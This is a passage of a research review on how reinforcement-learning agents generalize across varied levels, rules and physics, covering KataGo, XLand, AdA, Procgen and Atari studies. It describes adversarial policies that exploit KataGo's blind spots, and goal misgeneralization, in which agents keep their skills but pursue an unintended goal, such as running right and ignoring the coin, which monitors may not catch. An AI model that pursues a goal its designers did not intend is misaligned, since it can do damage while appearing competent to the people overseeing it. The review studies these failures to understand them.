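A generator like that of Kinetix still takes people a long time to write, but a generator can instead be learned from recordings. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trained a world model, a network that predicts the next image from past images and actions, for each of seven Procgen games, using a million recorded steps from 200 levels per game. The agent then trained entirely inside the model's predictions. Each "level" was a starting image from the recordings and a number of steps to play, and PLR chose which levels to repeat. The table compares scores on new levels of the real games, averaged over three training runs.

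| Game | Copying the recorded actions | Random imagined levels | Imagined levels chosen by PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Ninja | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Jumper | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Maze | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Heist | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Training on random imagined levels was usually little better than copying the recorded actions. Choosing the levels with PLR raised the score in all seven games, by 16% to 41%, a much better result than PLR had in JaxNav or Kinetix. This may be partly because the imagined episodes were short, at most 22 steps when drawn at random, and rewards in these games are rare. Many random episodes probably contained nothing to learn from, so even a rough way of rating them could improve the selection.

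The test levels again came from the same generator as the recorded ones. Güzel and colleagues note that the quality of the imagined levels depends on how varied the recordings are. Recordings in which only yellow keys open doors give a world model no evidence that a blue key could.

Language models can supply ideas that are missing from the recordings. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a language model to write levels as program code and PLR's formula to choose among them. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) has Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write entire games from short descriptions. The model produced versions of 8 Atari games and all 16 Procgen games, and every one passed the automatic checks on the first attempt.

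These games also run fast enough that an agent with a small network trained at an average of 1.07 million steps per second on a machine with four graphics processors. At that rate, the 256 million steps that each CoinRun agent needed would take about four minutes. People can play the games in a browser, and 20 volunteers played eight of them for 100 seconds each. The trained agents reached the average human score in six of the eight, although this took 81 million steps in the new version of CoinRun.

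The model can usually change a game in response to a single request. It turned an arctic game into a jungle game with the same mechanics, moved another game to a much larger map, and wrote a version of Breakout with three balls and smaller bricks. Truong and colleagues trained agents on such variants to show that the games can be learned. Whether an agent trained on many variants would cope with a new one is a harder question, because some requests changed more than the layout. For example, one variant of Flappy Bird keeps the same controls, but the bird has to drop through a hoop like a basketball instead of flying through gaps between obstacles.

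## What happens when the rules themselves vary in training?

How an agent copes with varied rules depends first on whether its input shows which rule applies. A robot with a laser scanner can detect whether it is in a maze or on open ground, but nothing on the gridworld's board shows which key opens the door.

### Stated rules and hidden rules

Suppose a sign beside the door shows the color of the key that works. The agent observes the sign along with the rest of the board, so the rule is now part of the state. The single policy of fetching the key that matches the sign is optimal in every variant and always takes one attempt. If the rule changes, the sign changes too, so the agent doesn't need memory or a way to detect the change.

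Without the sign, the agent can learn the rule only from the results of its actions, which takes extra attempts even if it has a memory. If the rule then changes, the agent also has to detect that what it learned no longer holds.

If an agent is told the current rule, someone else has to detect when the rule changes. For example, if a sign says which key opens a lock, whoever maintains the sign has to know when the lock has changed. An agent trained only with correct signs has never encountered an incorrect one, so it may keep trying the wrong key until the sign is corrected.

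### One Go network for many rule sets

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. The exact rules differ between countries and game servers. Most Go programs modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero support only one board size and one set of rules. This is partly because a standard AlphaZero network has layers that require an input of fixed shape, as *AlphaViT* explains.

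Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained a single KataGo network on many versions of the game. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses both to look ahead. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and the training program draws new rules for each game:

| Rule | What it settles | Values in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ko | Which repeated positions are illegal | Two versions, equally often |
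| Suicide | Whether players may capture their own stones | Allowed or forbidden, equally often |
| Komi | Points White gets for moving second | Usually within a few points of 7, but spread ten times as widely in 5% of games |
| Board size | Number of lines in each direction | 19 in half of games after the first two days, otherwise 9 to 18 |

Even without counting komi, this gives 44 combinations. The network receives the ko rule, the suicide rule and the komi as numbers. One of its first layers turns them into adjustments and adds these at every point on the board, so the rules can affect every later calculation. A separate input marks which points belong to the board, so the same network can play on boards of different sizes.

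Komi shows why the program has to state some rules. Suppose Black is 7 points ahead on the board near the end of a game. If komi is 7.5, White is winning by half a point and should play safely, but if it is 6.5, White is losing by half a point and needs to take risks. The board looks the same in both cases, and White can't discover the komi by experimenting because it has no effect until the final count.

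Wu, who posts in a Go forum as lightvector, reports that later training also varied the scoring between Chinese and Japanese rules and used boards as small as 7×7.

The published tests show little about how KataGo's strength varies with the rules. Wu compared it with other programs on the 19×19 board, with a komi of 7.5 and one common rule set. In one match, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a strong program from Facebook, after training with about a fiftieth of the computation. Training on many rule sets evidently didn't stop KataGo from playing very well under the standard one. Wu expected the variety to have only a limited effect on strength, but he did no comparison run without it.

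Each new version of the network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one, with the board size and rules drawn at random. This tested average strength, so a weakness on 9×9 boards, which made up less than 1% of training games after the first two days, could easily have gone unnoticed.

KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a list of specially trained versions of the Go program, offers some informal evidence on board sizes. According to the list, the official networks "start to behave nonsensically" on boards more than 30 lines wide. A volunteer trained one of them further on large boards for months, and the result almost always beats the official networks at those sizes. Another network, trained only on boards up to 15×15, can still play reasonably on 19×19, though it is weak compared with other programs. Networks can therefore extrapolate to moderately larger boards than they trained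 on, but not to much larger ones. A third network, trained for extra months on 9×9 boards alone, is probably among the strongest at that size but no longer evaluates other sizes accurately, an example of catastrophic forgetting.

A revision of the rules had a similar effect. Around the start of 2021, KataGo's developers corrected how their version of the Japanese rules handled a rare type of position. They caution on the KataGo rules page that older networks may misjudge such positions even in the updated program. Updating the program changes the rule it enforces but doesn't retrain the network.

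### An opponent that rule variety did not cover

KataGo trained under varied rules, but only against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained networks solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These networks started from random play and practiced against increasingly strong versions of KataGo.

One adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It took one corner of the board and left some stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, although those stones kept it from scoring points for the area. The adversary also passed, which ended the game, and won on points. KataGo had trained under the scoring rule that made this possible. A network that is given a rule can still misapply it in positions that rarely come up when it plays itself.

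The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones without detecting that the ring was about to be captured. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to beat any human player, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts can learn the trick, which is how KataGo lost 14 of the 15 games mentioned earlier. The adversaries lose to amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

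Adding the weakness to the training distribution did not fully remove it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the ring attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries still beat KataGo. One won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, using a different trick in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. Another used the ring attack to win 56% of games against a network from May 2024 that examined about 65,000 positions per move.

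### Games generated from a language of goals

KataGo's rule sets are all versions of Go. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D environment in which a program also generates the games. Each task has three parts:

- The world is a landscape of connected tiles at different heights, with movable objects in three colors and four shapes. A 9×9 grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes.
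- The game gives each player a goal made of simple statements about what is near, on, held by or seen by what. A goal can combine them, as in "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent".
- The other players are earlier agents, or simple programs that stand still or act at random.

An episode lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns a point for every step in which its goal is satisfied. It receives a camera view of the world and its own goal as inputs, but not the other players' goals. The criteria for success vary, while the laws of physics and the controls stay the same.

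Before the agent trained on a task, it and a random player each attempted the task ten times. The program kept the task only if the agent usually did better than the random player but rarely scored highly. In one comparison, training without this filter lowered a measure of the agent's performance on its weaker games by about 65%.

The final agent came from the last of five training runs, each of which started by imitating the best agent from the run before. When tested on 11,746 tasks that were not used in training, it scored at least one point out of 900 in 95% of them. The researchers examined the failures and judged all of those tasks impossible even for a person, for example because the agent had to make an uncooperative opponent pick something up. One point is a lenient threshold, but in nine out of ten test games the agent also reached at least 82% of a reference score based on the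 best agents available for that game.

The test games came from the same language of goals as the training games, so these results are mostly interpolation. The researchers also made 42 tasks by hand, some of which the training program could not have produced. In one, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place with a tool and walked up it.

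It never scored in several others:

- It couldn't build the series of ramps needed to climb several floors.
- In front of a chasm, it fell in instead of building a bridge. No training world contained a place from which the agent couldn't escape, and the researchers suggest that it had come to assume that it could not get trapped.
- It didn't lead another player to a target floor, even though that player was programmed to follow it. It would have had to experiment to find this out.

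Varied training had not taught the agent to lead the other player. It learned to do so in an easier version of the last task after its weights were updated over 100 million steps of further training, which took about 30 minutes of computing.

### A goal that changes halfway

During training, the agent's goal never changed within an episode. To test whether the agent could cope with such a change, Stooke and colleagues chose 500 tasks with simple goals and other players who stood still. They made each episode 50% longer than usual, replaced the goal after the first third, and measured performance only after the change. For comparison, they also ran the same agent with its memory cleared when the goal changed, as though a new episode were starting.

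The two versions performed almost equally well. The agent's experience with the old goal did not interfere with the new one, although training had not prepared it for the switch.

But the agent saw the new goal as soon as it applied, so the test provides no evidence that the agent can discover a change by itself. The network's design also makes the result less surprising. Its memory stores what the agent has seen, without the goal, and the network combines the two only afterward, so memory held little about the old goal that could have interfered. Having already explored the world for 450 steps might have helped the agent, but no clear advantage appeared.

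### Learning hidden rules by trial and error

Two years later, another DeepMind team added hidden rules to XLand. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called AdA and a system of "production rules", each with a condition and a result. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube takes their place. The training program can show the agent a rule, hide it, or hide only part of it, such as one of the objects.

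To make a task, the program picks a goal, then adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to create the objects it needs. It also adds useless objects and "dead-end" rules that can use up something essential, so an agent that just combines everything it finds may make the task impossible.

The agent therefore gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Between trials, the world returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory until a new task begins. In training, an episode had one to six trials.

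One test task, Wrong Pair Disappears, shows how much an agent can gain from remembering earlier trials. The goal is to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one at first. One hidden rule creates the cube from a certain pair of objects, and another destroys the objects in a wrong pair. In a simplified version with only two pairs, an agent that guesses would succeed in half of first trials. If it remembered the result, it would succeed in every later trial, averaging 4.5 successes in five trials, compared with 2.5 for an agent that guesses each time. AdA behaved much like the agent with memory. It tried combinations in the early trials, and once it found the right one, repeated it more quickly. With eight trials, its final score was close to that of a version with extra training on the test tasks.

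When given more trials, AdA scored higher in its last trial on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. The largest gain came from the second trial. With only one trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not measurably hurt its single-trial performance.

The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 handmade tasks. Both improved over a similar number of trials, though the people reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in training.

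### What the amount of training contributes

Bauer and colleagues varied one ingredient at a time, usually with a single training run per setting:

| Ingredient | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially on harder tasks and with a larger network |
| Memory length | About 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memory helped, most of all when the agent had many trials |
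| Network size | 6 to 265 million parameters in the main part | Larger networks did better, most of all when the agent had many trials |
| Type of memory | Running summary, or direct access to stored past steps | Direct access was essential for adapting |
| Choice of tasks | Random or selected | Selecting tasks helped strongly |

The larger pool had ten times as many games as the smaller one, but also 12.5 times as many worlds, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of varied rules from that of varied landscapes. A large network apparently overfit even with 200 million tasks. In CoinRun, where the network only had to handle new layouts, about 4,000 levels were enough to nearly close the gap between training and test performance.

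Larger networks gained less from a pool of simpler tasks than from an equally large pool of more complex ones. The largest network also needed a smaller one to imitate at the start of training. Without this help, it did much worse than the small network trained in the same way.

Prioritized level replay worked well for AdA but was no better than random sampling in JaxNav. One likely reason is that the agent can learn little from so many of the random tasks, as with the levels imagined by a world model. Bauer and colleagues also scored each task only on the last trial, which favors tasks that are still difficult after the agent has had time to adapt.

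The number of trials in training limited how long the agent kept improving. AdA trained on up to six trials and kept improving until about 13 trials. After training with up to 24 trials and a longer memory, it could adapt over episodes of more than 30 minutes. A longer memory alone did not help, because the agent had not learned to use it.

AdA could also learn from a demonstration. In one experiment, a better agent controlled AdA's body during the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened. AdA couldn't copy the demonstration perfectly, but it did better in later trials than it did without one, even though its training had included no demonstrations.

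### Hidden rules on a small board

Experiments like these need far more computing power than most research groups have. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) moved the idea to gridworlds like the one with the locked door. Their software includes millions of ready-made tasks, and simple agents can train on it at millions of steps per second. The tasks were hard for the researchers' baseline agents, so the difficulty does not come only from 3D vision and movement.

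*ARM-FM* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a program can freely combine rules such as "keys open doors of the same color" with goals such as "go to the blue box". The agent isn't told the rules, the objects start in random places, and touching the wrong object can make a task unsolvable.

Rutherford and colleagues tested SFL on the benchmark's generated rule sets. *ARM-FM* uses large pretrained models to write "reward machines", which split a task into stages and reward the agent for completing each one. Its experiments on the benchmark include settings with one, three, five and ten tasks. These test whether an agent can learn a few given tasks with better guidance, not whether training on millions of rule sets prepares it for a new one.

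### Reading, inferring or hedging

Training under varied rules can teach an agent to read the rules, infer them or settle on a compromise that works under several of them. Which of these it learns depends on the information it gets during an episode. When the rules are among its inputs, as in KataGo, reading them gives the best return. When they are hidden but early actions reveal them, an agent with memory does better by experimenting. AdA learned both to read rules and to experiment, because its training tasks showed some rules and hid others.

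An agent has to hedge when it can't find out the rule in time to use it. If KataGo's developers had varied the komi without giving the network its value, the network would have had to choose moves that were reasonable on average over all likely values. An agent also has to hedge when it can't undo a mistake and gets no second trial. Without memory, it has to hedge even where an agent with memory could learn the rule.

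Training on varied rules works best within the set of rules that the designers wrote down. KataGo has no input for a rule that its developers never thought of, and XLand's agent walked into the chasm because its worlds had never contained a trap. A few building blocks can produce an enormous number of new combinations, which is also why developers train language models on generated puzzles, but practice with those combinations may not prepare an agent for a new building block.

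The evidence on changes over time also has a gap. Stooke and colleagues changed the goal during an episode but showed the agent the new one. Bauer and colleagues hid the rules but kept them the same for all trials of a task, then cleared the agent's memory. Neither tested the harder problem an agent faces when a hidden rule changes after the agent has correctly worked it out and is relying on it.

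## Where does the robustness stop?

Training on many variants can leave an agent unprepared for at least three kinds of change. A quantity that varied in training can go beyond its training range, as when a robot has to carry a heavier load than any it practiced with. A feature that was the same in every variant can change, such as the starting position in a video game. Or a cue can stop meaning what it meant in training, as when the sign beside a door now shows the wrong key.

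### Parameters beyond the range

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues compared how agents performed inside and outside their training range on six simulated control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In MountainCar, it drives a car up a hill, and in Acrobot and Pendulum, it swings a pendulum up or holds it upright. The agent controls a two-legged walking robot in HalfCheetah and a one-legged one in Hopper.

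Each task has a default version with fixed physics, a random version that draws two or three parameters from ranges around the defaults, and an extreme version that draws them from the intervals just outside those ranges. These are the values for Hopper:

| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
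| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

An extreme variant is therefore outside the random range in every parameter. Most agents trained for 15,000 episodes on one version and then played 1,000 test episodes. The score is the share of test episodes in which the agent met a target, such as walking 20 meters. The table shows averages over the six tasks for networks without memory. A2C is an older learning method than PPO, and EPOpt trains on the worst episodes.

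| Training method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |

The default score is for agents trained and tested with fixed physics, and the interpolation score is for agents trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is harder to interpret because it is the geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from agents trained only with fixed physics. Only the third comes from agents trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one, which is the case that matters here.

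Packer and colleagues publish only the combined score, the geometric mean of three success rates, but it sometimes sets a useful lower limit on each rate. No success rate can exceed 100%, so if the geometric mean is G percent, each rate must be at least G³/100² percent. For A2C on CartPole, G is 93.6, so agents trained on the random version succeeded in at least 82% of extreme episodes. For PPO on Hopper, G is 10.4 and the lower limit is 0.1%, which is too low to be useful.

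The individual tasks differ far more than the averages suggest:

| Task | PPO, interpolation | PPO, extrapolation | EPOpt, interpolation | EPOpt, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100% | 86% | 99% | 74% |
| Acrobot | 73% | 65% | 69% | 65% |
| MountainCar | 84% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Pendulum | 32% | 0% | 77% | 55% |
| HalfCheetah | 95% | 39% | 99% | 53% |
| Hopper | 40% | 10% | 81% | 21% |

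CartPole probably extrapolates well because pushing the cart toward the side where the pole leans works for both long and short poles. Hopper has to land every jump, and a stronger motor or a heavier torso changes how it lands. Hopper agents trained with PPO failed in 60% of tests even within their training range. KataGo similarly lost to the ring attack under rules it had trained on.

In MountainCar, the agents did better outside the training range than inside it. The researchers found that many of the extreme variants combine a light car with a strong push, which makes the hill easy to climb. Performance therefore depends more on whether a parameter change makes the task harder than on whether it falls outside the training range.

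EPOpt's lead over plain PPO in average extrapolation also needs careful interpretation, because more than four-fifths of it comes from Pendulum, where plain PPO never succeeded even with the default physics. EPOpt helped the agent learn that task in the first place. On CartPole it lowered the extrapolation score, and when combined with A2C it usually failed to learn anything. RL², a method with memory, found no working policy on most of the tasks, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether memory helps beyond the training range.

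### Smooth averages and sudden falls

These tests can't show whether performance drops sharply at the boundary, because the extreme intervals begin exactly where the random range ends and a single score covers all of them. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) instead increased the size of the change in steps. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with PPO, either without variation or with one of several kinds of disturbance, and tested 12 policies for each training condition.

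One disturbance drew the walker's mass, friction, gravity and wind at the start of an episode, each from a bell curve around its default. Another added random noise to the walker's actions at every step. The numbers are average returns, and the strength, 0.2 or 0.4, is the width of the bell curve.

| Disturbance in the test | Trained without it | Trained with it at strength 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, none | 3,725 | 3,418 |
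| Physics, 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| Physics, 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |
| Action noise, none | 3,679 | 3,597 |
| Action noise, 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| Action noise, 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |

Training with varied physics did not clearly help this walker, even at the strength used in training. Training with action noise more than doubled its return at twice the training strength. The walker is an unfavorable case for varied physics, which often helped across the five tasks that Zhao and colleagues tested.

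Because a bell curve has no end point, the training range in this experiment has no exact boundary. But at strength 0.4, almost a third of the values drawn for each parameter are more than two training standard deviations from the default, where the policy had little training. The average return still declined steadily.

However, a gradual decline in average reward can hide sudden failures. A walker that falls earns no more reward in that episode. If it falls in slightly more variants each time the changes get stronger, the average drops gradually, even though within each variant the walker goes abruptly from walking to falling. To see this, testers have to raise one quantity until one policy fails, as Xie, Da and colleagues did with the Laikago robot. Its policy failed only when commands were delayed well beyond the training range.

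The 2026 tests by Hamed and colleagues show no fixed boundary either, since ranges wide enough to cover the test variants didn't reliably help.

Designers can't tell from training scores where robustness stops. Zhao and colleagues compared seven versions of PPO on five tasks with four kinds of disturbance. In 18 of the 20 combinations, versions with higher training returns tended to do worse in the disturbed tests, though some of these correlations were close to zero. Smaller networks were often more robust than networks of the usual size.

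### Features that were always the same

In the arcade game Amidar, the player moves along a grid of line segments, scores the first time it crosses each one, and has to avoid five enemies. Witty, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the game so they could edit it (*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). They trained a deep Q-network on the standard version, which always starts the same way, and then made small changes to the start.

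In one test, they marked a single segment as already crossed. This put the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent's reward fell to about a tenth. They also tried adding a segment, removing enemies, moving one enemy along its path, marking up to four segments as crossed, and starting the player somewhere else. The agent did worst with a new starting position or with segments already crossed. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed anything. Other agents, trained directly on these two versions, reached 90% and 77% of the original score, so neither was very hard to learn.

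The agent consistently overestimated how much reward it would get from the changed states, so its own forecasts gave no warning. However, the states where it did worst were also the furthest from anything it had met in training, as measured by activity in the last layer of its network. An operator could monitor that distance as a warning, even if the agent doesn't use it.

When the researchers made training more varied by beginning every episode with up to 50 random moves, the agent's reward nearly doubled on all five kinds of change. Random moves shift the player and the enemies and leave some segments already crossed, so the agent had probably practiced in situations close to the test. Although the result is good evidence for varied training, it only weakly supports the idea that varying one feature protects against changes in an unrelated one.

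Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested the same weakness on a larger scale. Their software, HackAtari, edits the memory of Atari games while they run and offers more than 224 variations. Most of them make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. For example, in one variation of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still.

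The researchers took agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games and tested them on one variation of each of 15 games. They also recruited about 130 people, who practiced one original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. The most robust of the standard agents, IMPALA, lost more than half its score in 10 of them, and the other standard agents lost more.

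Some agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images. Color changes hardly affected these agents because their decisions didn't depend on color, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores a lot. The best of these agents, which use decision trees, kept their losses below 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

These Atari results show what an agent can come to depend on when a feature never changes. They don't measure how well randomized training works, because none of the agents trained on varied games. But any randomized simulator also leaves many features unchanged. An agent that trains with cars of many colors and speeds may never have seen a stopped car. We can't infer from Freeway how badly such an agent would do, since variety in other features might make it less dependent on the cars' constant motion. The comparison with people is limited in a similar way, because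 the participants had only minutes of practice with the game but years of experience with other things that move and stop.

### The coin that moved

Pong shows why an agent can fail when a game gets easier. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so agents learn to use the paddle's height as a guide to the ball's height. When Blüml and colleagues kept the opponent still while the ball traveled toward the agent, the ball was as visible as before, but the paddle's height was no longer a good guide to the ball's.

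A cue can mislead an agent even after very varied training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels with different platforms, enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right end. When the coin was placed randomly in the test, the agents avoided obstacles as skillfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

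Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but uses them for a goal the designers did not intend. Pursuing either "get the coin" or "go right" had earned full reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor the intended goal. To check which goal the agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end. It kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

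Success rates alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs right often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but it didn't look for the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. A baseline agent collected the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at surviving.

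The same team as in the wall experiment found other false cues:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had never shown whether color or shape was what counted.
- In a maze with keys and chests, only opening a chest earned a reward, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

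A cue can also lose its value without anyone changing the environment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) includes a gridworld where the only difference from training is that the agent runs for longer. The agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection, and each shield destroys one monster. Once the monsters are gone, shields are useless, but an agent trained on short episodes has had little practice in a world without monsters.

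These failures are harder to notice than those in Amidar, where the agent stands still. The CoinRun agent moves confidently and reaches the end of the level, so a monitor that checks for falls or erratic movement would miss the failure. Langosco and colleagues also consider such failures potentially more harmful, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

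### How little variation can be enough

In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, or 2,000 out of 100,000. Larger shares helped further. The incentive this created was also small. If an agent that ignores the coin touches 59% of moved coins by accident, it loses only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward.

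Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last fifth of the level. The agents went on to collect coins anywhere in a level, even far outside the range of training positions, and their robustness did not stop abruptly at the limit of that range. The variation had made "run to the end" an unreliable strategy, and an agent that heads for a visible coin doesn't need to have met coins in every position. Jakobi argued for this kind of protection.

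The maze agent needed much more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent found cheese elsewhere more often as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the upper right is still a good first move when the cheese is always somewhere in that corner.

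No fixed share of varied levels is therefore safe. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if levels that separate the two goals are rare enough, a policy can come close to the best average return and still pursue the wrong goal. In its experiments, agents trained with domain randomization failed this way when such levels were present but rare. Choosing levels by regret often prevented the failure, because an agent with the wrong goal has high regret on those levels, so the program replays them more often. The method depends on good estimates of regret, as it did in JaxNav. In a version of the keys and chests task, plain randomization beat ACCEL when ACCEL used one of the regret estimates. If the generator always puts the coin at the right end, replaying levels can't reveal the mistake.

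### When performance declines gradually

The evidence doesn't show that robustness generally ends sharply at the edge of the training range. Performance tends to decline gradually when the best action changes gradually and the agent can correct small errors, as with a slightly longer pole. It can drop suddenly when an error can't be undone, as when a robot falls, or when a small change requires a different plan. If the agent relies on a cue that no longer holds, distance from the training range may not matter. An agent that learned to run right rather than to reach the coin fails in the same way whether the coin is in the middle of the level or near the start.

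Policies work further outside the training range when the same behavior works both inside and outside it. Packer and colleagues saw this in videos of HalfCheetah. Agents trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and could recover after falling on their faces. In the more extreme settings they also took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but harder to knock over. No one had programmed this gait for a particular mass or friction, and it would probably help with other disturbances too.

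Designers can also build what the variants have in common into the agent's inputs. *Curricula for Learning Robust Policies with Factored State Representations in Changing Environments* (Panayiotou and Simsek, 2024) uses a gridworld in which the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The lake's size, holes, start and goal can all change between episodes. One agent receives the whole grid as an image, while another receives only the distances to the goal from the cells around it.

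After training on 15 layouts, the agent given the image moved back and forth on new layouts without making progress. The agent given the distances did about as well as one trained on a new random layout in every episode, although it took 4.5 times as many moves as necessary. Good inputs weren't enough by themselves, since the agent given the distances solved only about a quarter of new layouts after training on a single one.

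The distances also make the task much easier, since an agent can act optimally by always stepping to the neighboring cell with the smallest distance. They stay useful on any lake as long as they account for every hole. Panayiotou and Simsek mention that warm weather could melt the ice partway through a crossing, but their lakes don't change during an episode. If a new hole opened and the distances stayed the same, an agent that followed them could walk into it.

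## Do agents trained on many variants learn to notice and adapt by themselves?

AdA learned to discover hidden rules by experimenting, although nobody programmed it to. Robots trained with randomized physics can develop a similar ability, even when their designers mainly wanted a policy that would transfer from simulation to reality.

### Why training rewards finding out

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) gives an early description of how this works. During training, the program clears the network's memory each time it draws a new environment, and after training, only the memory changes.

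The network learns to identify its environment even though this procedure has no explicit objective for doing so. It does this because a policy that uses early observations to choose later actions earns more reward than one that ignores them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes the result as a learning algorithm inside the agent's memory. The weights determine how the agent learns from evidence, and the memory holds what it has learned so far. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

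In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) explain why such a network should come to resemble a Bayesian reasoner. They study prediction, which is simpler than action. For example, suppose a program picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. A network sees the tosses in order and gives the probability of heads before each one. Its loss on each toss is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

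Bayes' rule gives the forecast with the lowest possible average loss. Before the first toss, that forecast is 50%. After one head, the probability that the coin is the first one is 90%, so the forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two heads, it is 89%. As the network's forecasts improve, they get closer to these numbers, even though nobody gives it Bayes' rule or tells it which coin is being tossed.

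A network without memory has to make the same forecast after every sequence of tosses, so it can't do better than 50% here. Genewein and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which applies to networks of any size. Memory alone isn't enough, because the network also has to be able to represent the best predictor, and training has to find the right weights.

### Disturbing the Rubik's cube hand

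Akkaya and colleagues expected wide randomization to lead to meta-learning, because a network of limited size can't memorize a separate solution for every variant. To look for signs of this, they ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times per trial. They recorded how long each flip took and how often the policy failed at it.

The policy was slowest on the first flip, then sped up and settled at about 4 seconds per flip, roughly 1.6 seconds faster. Failures were also most common early on. The researchers measured times only in trials that reached all 50 flips, because otherwise trials with difficult physics would have dropped out along the way, and the average time would have fallen even for a policy that learned nothing.

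The speed-up has another possible cause, because every trial started with the cube in a random position and later flips started from a better one. The researchers therefore disturbed the trials after the 10th flip and again after the 30th, in three ways:

| Disturbance | Right afterward | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped, physics unchanged | The next flip was clearly slower, but failures stayed close to zero | Flips got faster again |
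| New physics, memory kept | The next flip was slower, and failures were more common than after a memory wipe | Flips got faster again |
| A random joint stopped moving | Failures rose sharply | Failures declined, but performance never quite reached that of a hand whose joint was broken from the start |

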